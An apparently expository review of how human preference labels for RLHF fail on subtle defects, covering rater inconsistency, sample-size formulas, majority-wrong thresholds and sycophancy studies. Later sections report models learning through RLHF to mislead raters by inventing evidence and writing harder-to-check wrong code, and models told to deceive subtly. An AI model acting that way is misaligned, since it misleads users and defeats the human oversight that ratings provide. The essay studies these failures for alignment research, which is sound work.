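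In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of the 200 trials. One person had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

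Participants who missed a swap may still have had a preference, since they could no longer see the two answers side by side and had to rely on memory. And 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Still, the results show how easily people can justify an answer they didn't choose, including a false one.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar instability in two existing datasets. One was PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot answers. They searched for cases where one person's scores for nearly identical material differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and kept the 44 with exactly the same prompt, answer and model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as measurement failures such as not reading the answer, and one as a real but unsettled view. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50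 and 100.

The researchers selected all 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are. It is also unclear how often people were inconsistent in PRISM, because the paper's main text reports 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%, while an appendix gives about 55% of nearly 44,000 pairs. The classification also depended on the researchers' view of which subjects people could plausibly have preferences about.

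The other dataset was PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they thought differed only in wording, and in 16.7% of cases a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

They next tested whether inconsistent raters affect the majority label. For each rater, they measured how much the scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that rater's scores. They counted raters below the median ratio as consistent. These raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most scored it above 50. They report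 that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts.

The appendix supports a smaller figure. It reports that using only the consistent raters changed 17 labels, and using only the inconsistent ones changed 11. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%, while the two counts together make 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to combine two separate comparisons. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, where the majority among five raters can change easily.

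The consistency ratio is also flawed because it may partly separate people who judge severity from people who react to the topic. The prompts in PluriHarms range from harmless to clearly harmful. Someone who scores a mild question about child safety at 10 and a request for grooming advice at 95 will have widely varying scores within that theme, while someone who scores everything about children at 90 will look consistent. This could help explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

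Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. Their most useful evidence comes from repeated items, which most preference datasets lack. Zhang and colleagues inferred a difference of taste from the two answers, without checking whether the person who chose the shorter one would choose it again. A large part of the 75% could reflect lasting taste or a passing impression, and labels collected once can't show which.

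### When only some raters see the defect

All three readings of disagreement can lead a developer to discard evidence of a subtle failure. With the renewal programs, only one rater thought of 29 February. A developer who treats disagreement as noise lets the majority outvote that rater, while one who treats it as diversity may mistake the rater's vote for a minority preference for longer code.

Screening for consistency can be worse, because it can favor raters who never notice a bug over raters who sometimes do. A rater who prefers B's layout, but rejects B after noticing its bug, might have an independent 20% chance of noticing it in each session. This rater's choice would change between two sessions 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). A rater who likes the same layout and never notices the bug chooses B every time and passes the check.

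A preference label alone doesn't show what raters disagree about because, as Buyl and colleagues point out, it records a choice without the reason for it. Written explanations, such as those in HelpSteer3-Preference, can preserve the reason, but the standard Bradley-Terry loss uses only the choice.

Nor does the amount of disagreement show how serious or how well hidden a defect is. If each rater independently notices it with probability d, the chance that exactly one of two raters notices is

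2 × d × (1 − d)

The rate of disagreement about correctness is 50% when d is 50%, 32% when d is 20%, and 9.5% when d is either 95% or 5%. An obvious defect and a nearly invisible one therefore produce the same small amount of disagreement, because almost everyone marks the answer down in the first case and almost nobody does in the second.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to distressed Reddit posts in its default style, as a friend and as a therapist. The friend replies were more likely to endorse the poster's own account of events, including who was to blame, which the researchers argue could reinforce a harmful interpretation. When lay raters looked for this behaviour, their majority vote found only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified. The lay raters also considered the friend and therapist replies similarly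 helpful and desirable, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have little sign of this difference.

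## The smallest difference that noisy comparisons can detect

Independent mistakes cancel out as votes accumulate, so a real preference can be detected despite random error, but this can take a very large number of votes. The number depends on the preference margin, δ, which is how far the probability of preferring one option lies from 50%. If raters prefer model A's answers to model B's 56% of the time, δ is 0.06.

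By the usual statistical standards, the number of votes it takes to detect a margin is about

n = 2.63 / δ²

A margin of 0.06 takes about 730 votes. Half that margin takes four times as many, or about 2,900.

### Where the formula comes from

Suppose n raters vote and have no real preference. Model A's share of the votes will vary by chance around 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√n, which is five percentage points for 100 votes. Testing at 5% significance means declaring a winner only when the share is more than 1.960 standard errors from 50%, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time.

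Now suppose that raters do prefer A, by a margin of δ. The observed share varies around 0.5 + δ, and the tester wants it to cross the threshold 90% of the time, which statisticians call 90% power. A normally distributed result falls more than 1.282 standard errors below its average 10% of the time, so the true share must lie that far beyond the threshold. The margin has to cover both distances:

δ = (1.960 + 1.282) × 0.5/√n

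Solving for n gives 3.242²/(4δ²), or 2.63/δ², so the smallest margin that n votes can reliably detect is 1.62/√n. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the general version for benchmark scores, which replaces the variance of an evenly split vote with the variance of the difference between two models' scores.

Random flips make the margin smaller. If each label has a probability ε of being reversed, A keeps most of its own votes and gains a few of B's, so its recorded share is

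(1 − ε)(0.5 + δ) + ε(0.5 − δ) = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)δ

If raters flip each label with probability ε, the margin between the true win rate and 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, and the number of comparisons needed to detect it is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε)². Agreement of 73% between raters implies a flip rate of 16% if their mistakes are independent, which means 2.16 times as many comparisons are needed. The multiplier is 4 at a flip rate of 25% and 100 at 45%.

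The same factor appears in training. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) studied direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They corrected the training loss for a known flip rate and proved, for a simplified class of models, an upper limit on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one. That limit is proportional to 1/((1 − 2ε)√n), so matching the limit for data without flips takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data.

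### A defect in 2% of answers

Suppose model B has a defect in 2% of its answers, model A has none, and the two are otherwise equal. A rater notices the defect 30% of the time and votes for A, and otherwise picks at random. When B's answer has the defect, A gets 65% of the votes, which is the 30% from raters who notice plus half of the remaining 70%. On the other 98% of pairs, the votes split evenly. Overall, A gets 50.3% of the votes.

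The margin is therefore 0.003, and detecting it takes about 292,000 votes. With a 16% flip rate, it takes about 632,000. HelpSteer3-Preference has only about 40,000 comparisons.

The table shows what smaller and larger collections could detect. The last two columns give the share of B's answers that would need to have the defect, still assuming that raters notice it 30% of the time.

| Votes | Smallest detectable margin | Better model's share of votes | Defect rate needed, no flips | Defect rate needed, 16% flips |
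|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 55.1% | 34% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 51.6% | 10.8% | 15.9% |
| 40,000 | 0.008 | 50.8% | 5.4% | 7.9% |
| 292,000 | 0.003 | 50.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016 | 50.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% |

### Finding the right pairs

If the tester compares only pairs in which B's answer has the defect, the margin is 0.15 and 117 votes are enough, or 253 with the flips. Selecting pairs this way multiplies the margin by 50 and divides the number of votes needed by 2,500, while removing every flip divides that number by only 2.16. A random sample of pairs would still require about 26,300 votes even if every rater noticed the defect every time.

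The difference is so large because pairs without the defect add noise. A random set of 5,850 comparisons contains about 117 with the defect, and on those A gets about 17.5 votes more than half. The standard error for those 117 votes is about 5.4, so the surplus is easy to detect. Across all 5,850 votes, the standard error rises to about 38, and the surplus is too small to distinguish from noise. Eliminating flips doesn't remove this noise, because raters who have no reason to prefer either answer are still guessing.

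The tester therefore needs 117 votes if they can select the affected pairs in advance, 5,850 if they can only pick them out after collecting votes on a random sample, and 292,000 if they can't identify the pairs at all.

A rough filter also greatly reduces the number of votes needed. If the defect shows up only in code that handles dates, restricting the test to such prompts might raise its frequency from 2% to 10%. The margin would be five times larger, and about 11,700 votes would be enough. But the developer has to suspect dates already. A developer who can reliably recognise the defect doesn't need votes to establish that B has it, only to find out whether raters penalise it.

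### How close real models are

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) applied the formula to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. It covered 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each, not counting ties. In most pairs, the models were easy to tell apart. In the median pair, the better model won 82% of the votes, a margin of 0.321 over an even split, and 26 votes would have been enough to show that it was better.

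Six of the 34 pairs, or 17.6%, had margins of 0.10 or less. Detecting a margin of 0.10 takes 263 votes, and detecting the median margin in this group, 0.072, takes about 506. With so few pairs, the true proportion of close pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 34%. Lee notes that pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes, which could make close pairs look rarer than they are.

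Images and code gave similar results. In Pick-a-Pic, where people choose between two AI-generated images, 14.2% of comparisons (710 of 5,016) had margins of 0.10 or less. In BigCodeArena, where people can run the programs before voting, the figure was 41% (27 of 66 pairs of models). The median margins among these close cases were 0.045 and 0.049. Detecting margins of that size takes about 1,300 and 1,100 votes, according to the formula. Lee reports about 1,600 and 1,364, which would fit a power of 95% instead of 90%.

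The image and code percentages are less reliable than the one for Chatbot Arena because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten votes. If people prefer one option 70% of the time, about a third of ten-vote samples will still split 5–5 or 6–4 in either direction, so a clear preference would count as a close case. The code result still suggests that being able to run a program doesn't make the choice obvious. Lee's explanation is that people also care about readability, efficiency and the look of the interface. Raters can also miss a bug like the one on 29 February even after running the program.

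People who see no difference often vote anyway. Among the close pairs in Chatbot Arena, the median tie rate was 21.1%, compared with 11.4% across all well-sampled pairs. In the worked example, arbitrary votes account for nearly all of the comparisons needed. If everyone who noticed no difference called a tie, only 0.6% of comparisons would produce a winner, and A would always win. Six unanimous votes are enough for statistical significance, and about 1,550 comparisons would yield at least six with 90% probability. Real raters would rarely do this, since two answers almost always differ in some way that gives them a reason to choose one.

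### Whether curated prompts help

MT-Bench compares models on a fixed set of prompts with explicit rubrics. For pairs of models that appear in both MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, Lee measured how much the win rate varied from prompt to prompt. The median variance was 0.102 in Chatbot Arena and 0.066 in MT-Bench, and the median ratio of Chatbot Arena variance to MT-Bench variance was 1.49. Lee concludes that curated prompts reduce noise and make differences easier to detect.

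The real reduction is probably smaller. Almost every prompt in Chatbot Arena received just one vote for a given pair of models, so each prompt's win rate could only be 0% or 100%, and the variance between prompts includes all the randomness of individual votes. MT-Bench has several votes per prompt, and Lee counts that randomness separately, as a variance of 0.015. Adding it back to MT-Bench's variance between prompts reduces the ratio to about 1.3.

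It is also unclear whether MT-Bench produces larger margins than Chatbot Arena. Its reported median margin is 0.285, compared with 0.321 in Chatbot Arena, although Lee describes the MT-Bench margins as larger. Three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and their median was 0.037, which implies that 1,878 votes would be needed to detect a difference that small. However, when Lee drew random samples of 50 votes, the median result was 6.6 standard errors from an even split in MT-Bench and 3.9 in Chatbot Arena.

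Curation reduces coverage, which matters more for rare failures. If a defect occurs in 2% of answers, a benchmark of 80 prompts has about a 20% chance of never triggering it.

### Whether a better allocation of votes helps

Lee also asks whether a tester could do better by collecting more votes on some types of prompt than on others. In the mathematical model, each type has its own frequency and margin. The strength of the signal, μ, is the average of the squared margins, weighted by frequency. The tester can divide B votes among the types in any way and can change the division as results come in.

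The theorem states that for any plan, there is some arrangement of margins with signal strength μ for which the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a miss is at least

½ × exp(−C × B × μ)

where C is a constant. Giving each type votes in proportion to its frequency achieves this rate, apart from the constant. No other plan can do substantially better in the worst case.

The proof relies on the fact that extra votes for one type must come from another. In the worst case, the entire signal lies in the type that gets the fewest votes relative to its frequency. A proportional plan gives every type the same number of votes relative to its frequency, so no type is undersampled.

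Lee takes this to mean that no allocation of votes can help a comparison when the signal is diffuse, or spread evenly across many types of prompt. That is true, but there is a simpler reason, which is that if every type has the same margin, a vote is equally informative whichever type the tester uses it on. The worst case in the proof is different because the signal is concentrated in one type and the tester doesn't know which.

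A second theorem describes when a tester can find the right type of prompt. The tester first spends a few votes on every type, then spends the rest on the types with the largest apparent margins. This works better than a proportional plan when much of the signal is in a few types. Suppose the prompts in the worked example fall into 50 equally common types, and the defect affects all of B's answers in one type and none elsewhere. Under Lee's rule of thumb, the tester would spend about 40 votes screening each type, or 2,000 in all, and then keep 10% to 30% of the types. If the tester keeps ten, the affected type will be among them about 73% of the time. When it is, the defect appears in 10% of the remaining comparisons, and detecting it takes another 11,700 votes. The total is about 13,700 votes, compared with 292,000 without screening.

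This works only if the defect is more common in some types of prompt than in others. If the tester sorts prompts by language and the defect concerns dates, it will be about equally common in every type, and screening will waste votes. Lee tried the method on existing votes from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. In Chatbot Arena, it didn't improve power on average, but the prompts had to be grouped into broad types, such as language, and a finer grouping might have done better. In MT-Bench, where each question could be its own type, average power rose from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain in a few of the 15 pairs.

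### Earlier results from machine translation

Machine translation researchers had already found the same limit. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) calculated that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 judgments, even if the rater made no random errors. Some sentences are translated better than others, so the average score depends on which sentences are chosen. The top five Chinese-to-English systems in a 2019 competition were less than three points apart.

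Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, examined 4,004 comparisons between translation systems at Microsoft. Each comparison had about 1,200 judgments, and they concluded that most needed more. Statistical methods for reducing variance typically made the data about 1.2 times as efficient, but the comparisons needed a 2- to 10-fold improvement. Stopping early when a result was already clear, or seemed unlikely to become clear, saved 18% of judgments at the same average power.

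Research on language models has found similar results. In simulations with 1,000 test items, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that separating two models on one common measure took at least 25 ratings per item. Few test sets have that many. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that results become less significant when the analysis accounts for differences between raters, so even more ratings are needed.

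### As answers converge

So far, we have assumed that raters have a fixed chance of noticing one particular defect. Sun and colleagues instead model how raters compare answers on general quality. They multiply the gap in quality between two answers by the rater's ability, then use the Bradley-Terry curve to get the probability that the rater picks the better one. A rater with zero ability guesses, and the probability of picking the better answer approaches 1 as ability increases.

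If the quality of answers to a prompt follows a bell curve, the share of correct labels depends only on the rater's ability multiplied by the spread in quality. When the spread is the standard deviation of the quality gap between two answers, a product of 1 gives 67.5% correct labels, 2 gives 77.8%, and about 3.2 gives 84.3%. Sun and colleagues define the spread by single answers, but their percentages match the spread of the gap. A product of 0.2 gives only about 54% correct labels.

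Doubling raters' ability therefore has the same effect as doubling the spread, so better raters may not produce better labels if the answers become more alike at the same time. As the spread shrinks towards zero, the labels of any rater with limited ability approach coin flips. This would help explain why researchers at OpenAI agreed only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model.

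Sun and colleagues used simulated raters to test how the difference in quality between two answers affects training, treating an existing reward model's scores as true quality. They generated ten answers to each prompt and trained new reward models on either the two middle-ranked answers or the best and the worst. Models trained on the middle-ranked pairs were often of little use for picking better answers. Pairs chosen at random, as in ordinary data collection, differed in quality almost as little as the middle-ranked pairs.

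They found that comparing answers to different prompts helped, because such answers tend to differ more in quality. But a simulated rater can score any two answers on the same scale, while a person may have no idea whether a good letter of condolence is better than a correct piece of code.

Attention has much the same effect as ability. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the quality gap by a factor for the rater's attention, and shows that the information each label carries about the gap falls with the square of that factor. The detection rate has the same effect in the worked example, so if raters noticed the defect 15% of the time instead of 30%, the test would need about 1.17 million votes instead of 292,000. When both attention and the quality gap are unknown, one comparison can't separate them, so a serious defect that few people notice can look the same as a minor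 one that many notice.

### Telling models apart and teaching a reward model

A dataset that is far too small to tell two models apart may still be large enough to teach a reward model about a defect. Comparing the models means estimating one number, the overall share of votes each one wins, but a reward model can learn that answers with a certain feature tend to lose, whichever model wrote them.

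In 40,000 random comparisons between A and B from the worked example, about 800 contain the defect, and A wins about 520 of those, 120 more than half. Across all 40,000 comparisons, the standard error of A's vote total is 100, so an excess of 120 votes could easily be luck. On the 800 pairs alone, the standard error is only about 14 votes, so the preference for A is clear. A reward model that can recognise the defect would fit a score gap of about 0.62 in A's favour, or 0.41 with a 16% flip rate.

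If the network can't distinguish code that fails on 29 February from code that handles it, noise in the other 39,200 votes hides those 800, just as it does in a simple count of wins. The network would also learn much less from 800 unrelated mistakes, each noticed by 30% of raters, than from one mistake that appears 800 times.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analysed a task in which examples fall into two clusters, each with its own preferred answer, and a fraction of the labels are flipped. They proved that error on new examples stays near zero as long as the flip rate is below 50% by more than a margin proportional to √(log N/N), where N is the number of examples. With well-separated clusters and enough data, the model can therefore learn the right rule even if nearly half the labels are wrong. The margin is larger when the clusters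 overlap more, so the same flip rate then requires much more data. Every example in their task concerned the preference they wanted to teach, so conditions were far more favourable than when a defect appears in only 2% of answers.

A developer can come closer to that situation by choosing which pairs to label. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the most informative comparisons have a large difference in the relevant features and an outcome that isn't nearly certain. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) chooses pairs automatically on the same principle. When two answers differ in only one feature, a label gives the most information about how much weight raters give that feature if about 92% of them would choose the same answer. For a subtle failure, good pairs would differ only in the defect, such as two copies of the same program with and without the leap-year bug.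 Ordinary pairs also differ in length, layout and tone, which adds noise to the vote.

### The assumption of independence

The sample sizes above assume that raters' votes are independent, which becomes less safe as the margin shrinks. If every two votes have a small correlation ρ, matching the information in n independent votes takes

n(1 − ρ) / (1 − nρ)

votes, according to a formula that Lee derives. The denominator reaches zero when ρ is 1/n, and beyond that no number of votes is enough. For the 117 votes on pairs with the defect, the limit is a correlation of about 0.009. For the 292,000 votes on random pairs, it is about 0.000003. Lee found no sign of correlation between votes on the same prompt in Chatbot Arena, but hardly any prompt there had two votes for the same pair of models, so the check could not have found much.

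A slight preference for one model's style can also cancel a margin of 0.003. If raters who miss the defect chose B 50.3% of the time because of its style, the two models would tie, however many people voted.

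## Failures that most raters miss together

When enough raters miss a defect, the defective answer can win the vote, as the broken subscription program did. How many it takes depends on how strongly those raters prefer the defective answer. Once there are enough of them, collecting more labels only makes the wrong result more certain.

### When the majority is wrong

Take a pair in which one answer has a defect that a share d of raters notice. Suppose that everyone who notices it votes for the sound answer, and that the rest choose the failing answer with probability 0.5 + b. A positive b means that the failing answer reads better. Its share of the votes is

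(1 − d)(0.5 + b)

which is more than half when

b > d / (2(1 − d))

If 30% of raters notice the defect, the failing answer wins when more than about 71% of the other raters prefer it. If only 10% notice, that threshold falls to about 56%.

| Raters who notice the defect | Share of the other raters the failing answer needs to win |
|---|---|
| 5% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 55.6% |
| 20% | 62.5% |
| 30% | 71.4% |
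| 40% | 83.3% |
| 50% | It can't win |

In the example of the program that fails on 29 February, 20% of raters noticed the bug and 75% of the others preferred the broken version, well above the 62.5% at which it would get half of all votes. A single rater picks the broken program 60% of the time, while the majority picks it 68% of the time with five raters, 85% with 25, and 98% with 101.

Flipping 16% of labels at random would only reduce the broken program's share from 60% to 56.8%.

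The threshold is lower if some raters notice the defect but still prefer the failing answer. Someone might spot the leap-year bug and still think the tidier program is better. If 30% of raters notice the defect and one in five of them still prefers the failing answer, that answer needs only 63% of the raters who miss it, instead of 71%.

Whether real failures cross the threshold depends on the size of b. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provide a rough guide in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as politeness and use of references, and then predicted the raters' choices from those features. A single feature changed the probability of winning by at most about six percentage points. With a b of 0.06, a flawed answer wins a majority only if fewer than about 11% of raters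 notice the defect. But an answer can have several attractive features at once. Three of that strength would raise its probability of winning among raters who miss the defect to 67%, enough for a majority even if a quarter of all raters notice it.

Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness helped too. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for collecting preferences, warns that longer or more confident answers may win even when they contain no better information. It adds that many such biases reflect how people judge rather than labelling mistakes, so they are hard to eliminate during collection.

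### Persuasive answers to false beliefs

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters would prefer a persuasive answer that agreed with a user's mistake over one that corrected it. They compiled 266 misconceptions, about half from a benchmark of common falsehoods and a podcast about health fads. GPT-4 wrote the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. In each comparison, the user stated a misconception, one answer agreed with it, and the other explained why it was wrong.

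Five crowd workers judged each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons. They saw only the prompt and the two answers, and were told not to check facts elsewhere. None had stated the misconception themselves, so they had no personal stake in being told they were right.

The false answers were unusually persuasive. The researchers told a language model to deceive people subtly, sampled 4,096 attempts at each answer and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They did this only for the false answers.

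Sharma and colleagues sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability that Claude 2 assigned to each one being true. They counted both individual votes and the majority among the five raters. Raters tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably at the harder levels. The researchers suggest that combining more people's preferences could improve a reward model, but conclude that feedback from non-experts may not be enough to eliminate sycophancy.

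These conclusions are compatible, because a majority vote picks the more popular answer more often than a single rater does. If 70% of raters prefer a correction, a majority of five raters will choose it 84% of the time. If only 45% prefer it, the majority will choose it 41% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" at the hardest level may be true. That level includes the false claim that a moving object will eventually stop unless a force acts on it, but also the claims that learning a foreign language improves critical thinking and that processed food has made human diets worse. A rater who agrees with either of the last two claims hasn't obviously made a mistake.

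The reward model for Claude 2, which learned partly from human judgments, had similar trouble. It usually scored a full correction above the false answer, but at the hardest level it preferred the false answer 45% of the time. When the correction was a bare denial such as "I don't think that's right", it preferred the false answer 95% of the time, though this probably reflects how much it favored detail more than how much it favored truth.

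### Wrong answers that look right

A rater who can't check the facts has to judge an answer by how it looks. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) measured how well an answer's appearance predicts whether it is right. They collected 3,019 short answers that Apple's on-device language model had given with high stated confidence, of which 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. They trained classifiers to tell the right answers from the wrong ones using 15 visible features, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence.

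The simpler classifier had an AUROC of 0.548, and a more flexible one had 0.566. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rater who compared one correct answer with one wrong one, using these features as well as the simpler classifier did, would pick the correct answer about 55% of the time.

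Pandey and colleagues call this equivalent to chance because it is reliably below 0.60, which they consider the minimum for a useful filter. The margin of error runs from 0.525 to 0.571, so a faint signal remains. They also say this model's errors are harder to spot than those of three similar models, but their figure for one of them, Gemma, is slightly lower at 0.542. The figures for the other two are 0.591 and 0.641.

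The study had no human participants, and a person who knows the subject can recognise a wrong answer however it looks. Short answers also offer few clues, and the model has only about three billion parameters. The researchers found the errors more easily by asking the model the same question five times and checking whether its answers matched, which gave an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on maths problems. A rater who sees a single answer from each model can't make that check.

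A majority vote goes wrong only if raters respond to something that favours the failing answer. An error that looks just like a correct answer is not enough, because b is then zero.

Confident wording may be one reason most raters miss the same errors. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time (55% in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese).

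Strong wording was a poor guide to accuracy. On multiple-choice questions in those languages and Mandarin, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. For two Llama models, the figures were 39% and 49%. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, and the Llama models were no more accurate.

Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate that people would rely on a wrong, strongly worded answer from GPT-4o nearly 10% of the time. That estimate assumes that reliance doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. In the experiment, it couldn't depend on this because participants never saw the answer itself. The study shows that many people respond to confident wording in the same way, but not how often they would still rely on a confidently worded answer if they could read the error in it.

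### How training changes the errors that remain

Training can make a model's remaining mistakes harder to notice, even if no answer becomes more deceptive. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 20% of its answers. Half of the mistakes are obvious, and 90% of raters notice each one. The other half are well hidden, and 10% of raters notice each one. On average, a rater has a 50% chance of noticing a mistake.

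Now suppose training cuts the obvious mistakes from 10% of answers to 1% and leaves the hidden ones at 10%. The model is now wrong 11% of the time instead of 20%, but the chance that a rater notices a random mistake has dropped from 50% to 17%. Mistakes that a rater would miss have fallen only from 10% of answers to 9.1%.

Hidden failures can also become more common if they tend to accompany something raters like. In standard RLHF, ideal training would multiply the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to one.

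If failing answers win their comparisons 60 to 40, the reward model scores them 0.41 higher. With β at 1, this raises the odds of a failing answer by half, so a failure that occurred in 10% of answers now occurs in 14%. With β at 0.2, the odds rise 7.6-fold and the failure occurs in 46% of answers. By contrast, if answers with an obvious defect lose 95 to 5, the defect drops from 10% of answers to 0.6% even with β at 1.

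This assumes every failing answer gets the higher score. If raters like tidy layouts, and tidy answers are no more likely than others to contain the bug, training will make answers tidier and leave the bug as common as before. The bug becomes more common only if it occurs more often in the kind of answer raters prefer.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process for answers that agree with a user's false belief, and identifies a form of rater bias that predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. According to the summary of this result in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the direction of the model's drift depends on the covariance between agreement and reward among the answers it already gives. To a first approximation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others.

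Sharma and colleagues show how this selection can go wrong. They again told a model to deceive and sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception. Some of the answers were truthful anyway. A perfect judge, which picked a truthful answer whenever there was one, still picked a false answer for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions. The Claude 2 reward model picked a false answer for about 75%. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a false answer when a truthful one was available.

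### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this problem with human raters. People judged a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning, on two tasks where the researchers could determine the right answer.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

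For QuALITY, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For APPS, the raters were ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had trained both groups and removed people who were careless or tended to agree with whatever the model argued. They paid raters more for correct judgments.

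The models were seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder. The researchers trained the QuALITY model twice, once with a reward model trained on human judgments of arguments about such questions, and once with a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's judgments.

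Raters judged answers to 250 questions for each task without knowing which version of the model had written them, and no rater saw the same question twice. In all three settings, they approved more answers from the trained model than from the version before training, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
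|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column gives the false positive rate, which rose by 24.1 points in the first setting and 18.3 points on APPS. The researchers calculated it only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed doesn't explain the increase. In the first setting, raters did worse than chance after the model was trained.

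If an average of 65.1% of raters approve a wrong answer, at least 30% of the wrong answers must have majority approval, because average approval of the others can't exceed 50%. For the Chatbot Arena version, the minimum is 40%. The 47.9% average on APPS is too low to guarantee that a majority approved any wrong program.

Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the change wasn't due to a few gullible raters. They didn't try less hard, either. On QuALITY, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

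After training, the models' wrong answers were harder to catch. On QuALITY, both the original and trained models invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes nonsensical. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The original model also sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, while the trained model argued more consistently.

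The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic than the original model's, so raters had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. They also had fewer of the obvious weak spots that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the rater wrote. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests but all of the rater's.

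Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, which depended only on whether the answer was correct. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the larger rise, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### A flaw in the QuALITY experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the QuALITY model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The training code cut each story to about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened versions didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the story, so they could score an argument only by how convincing it sounded.

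When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both the language model and the reward model the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose with reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%.

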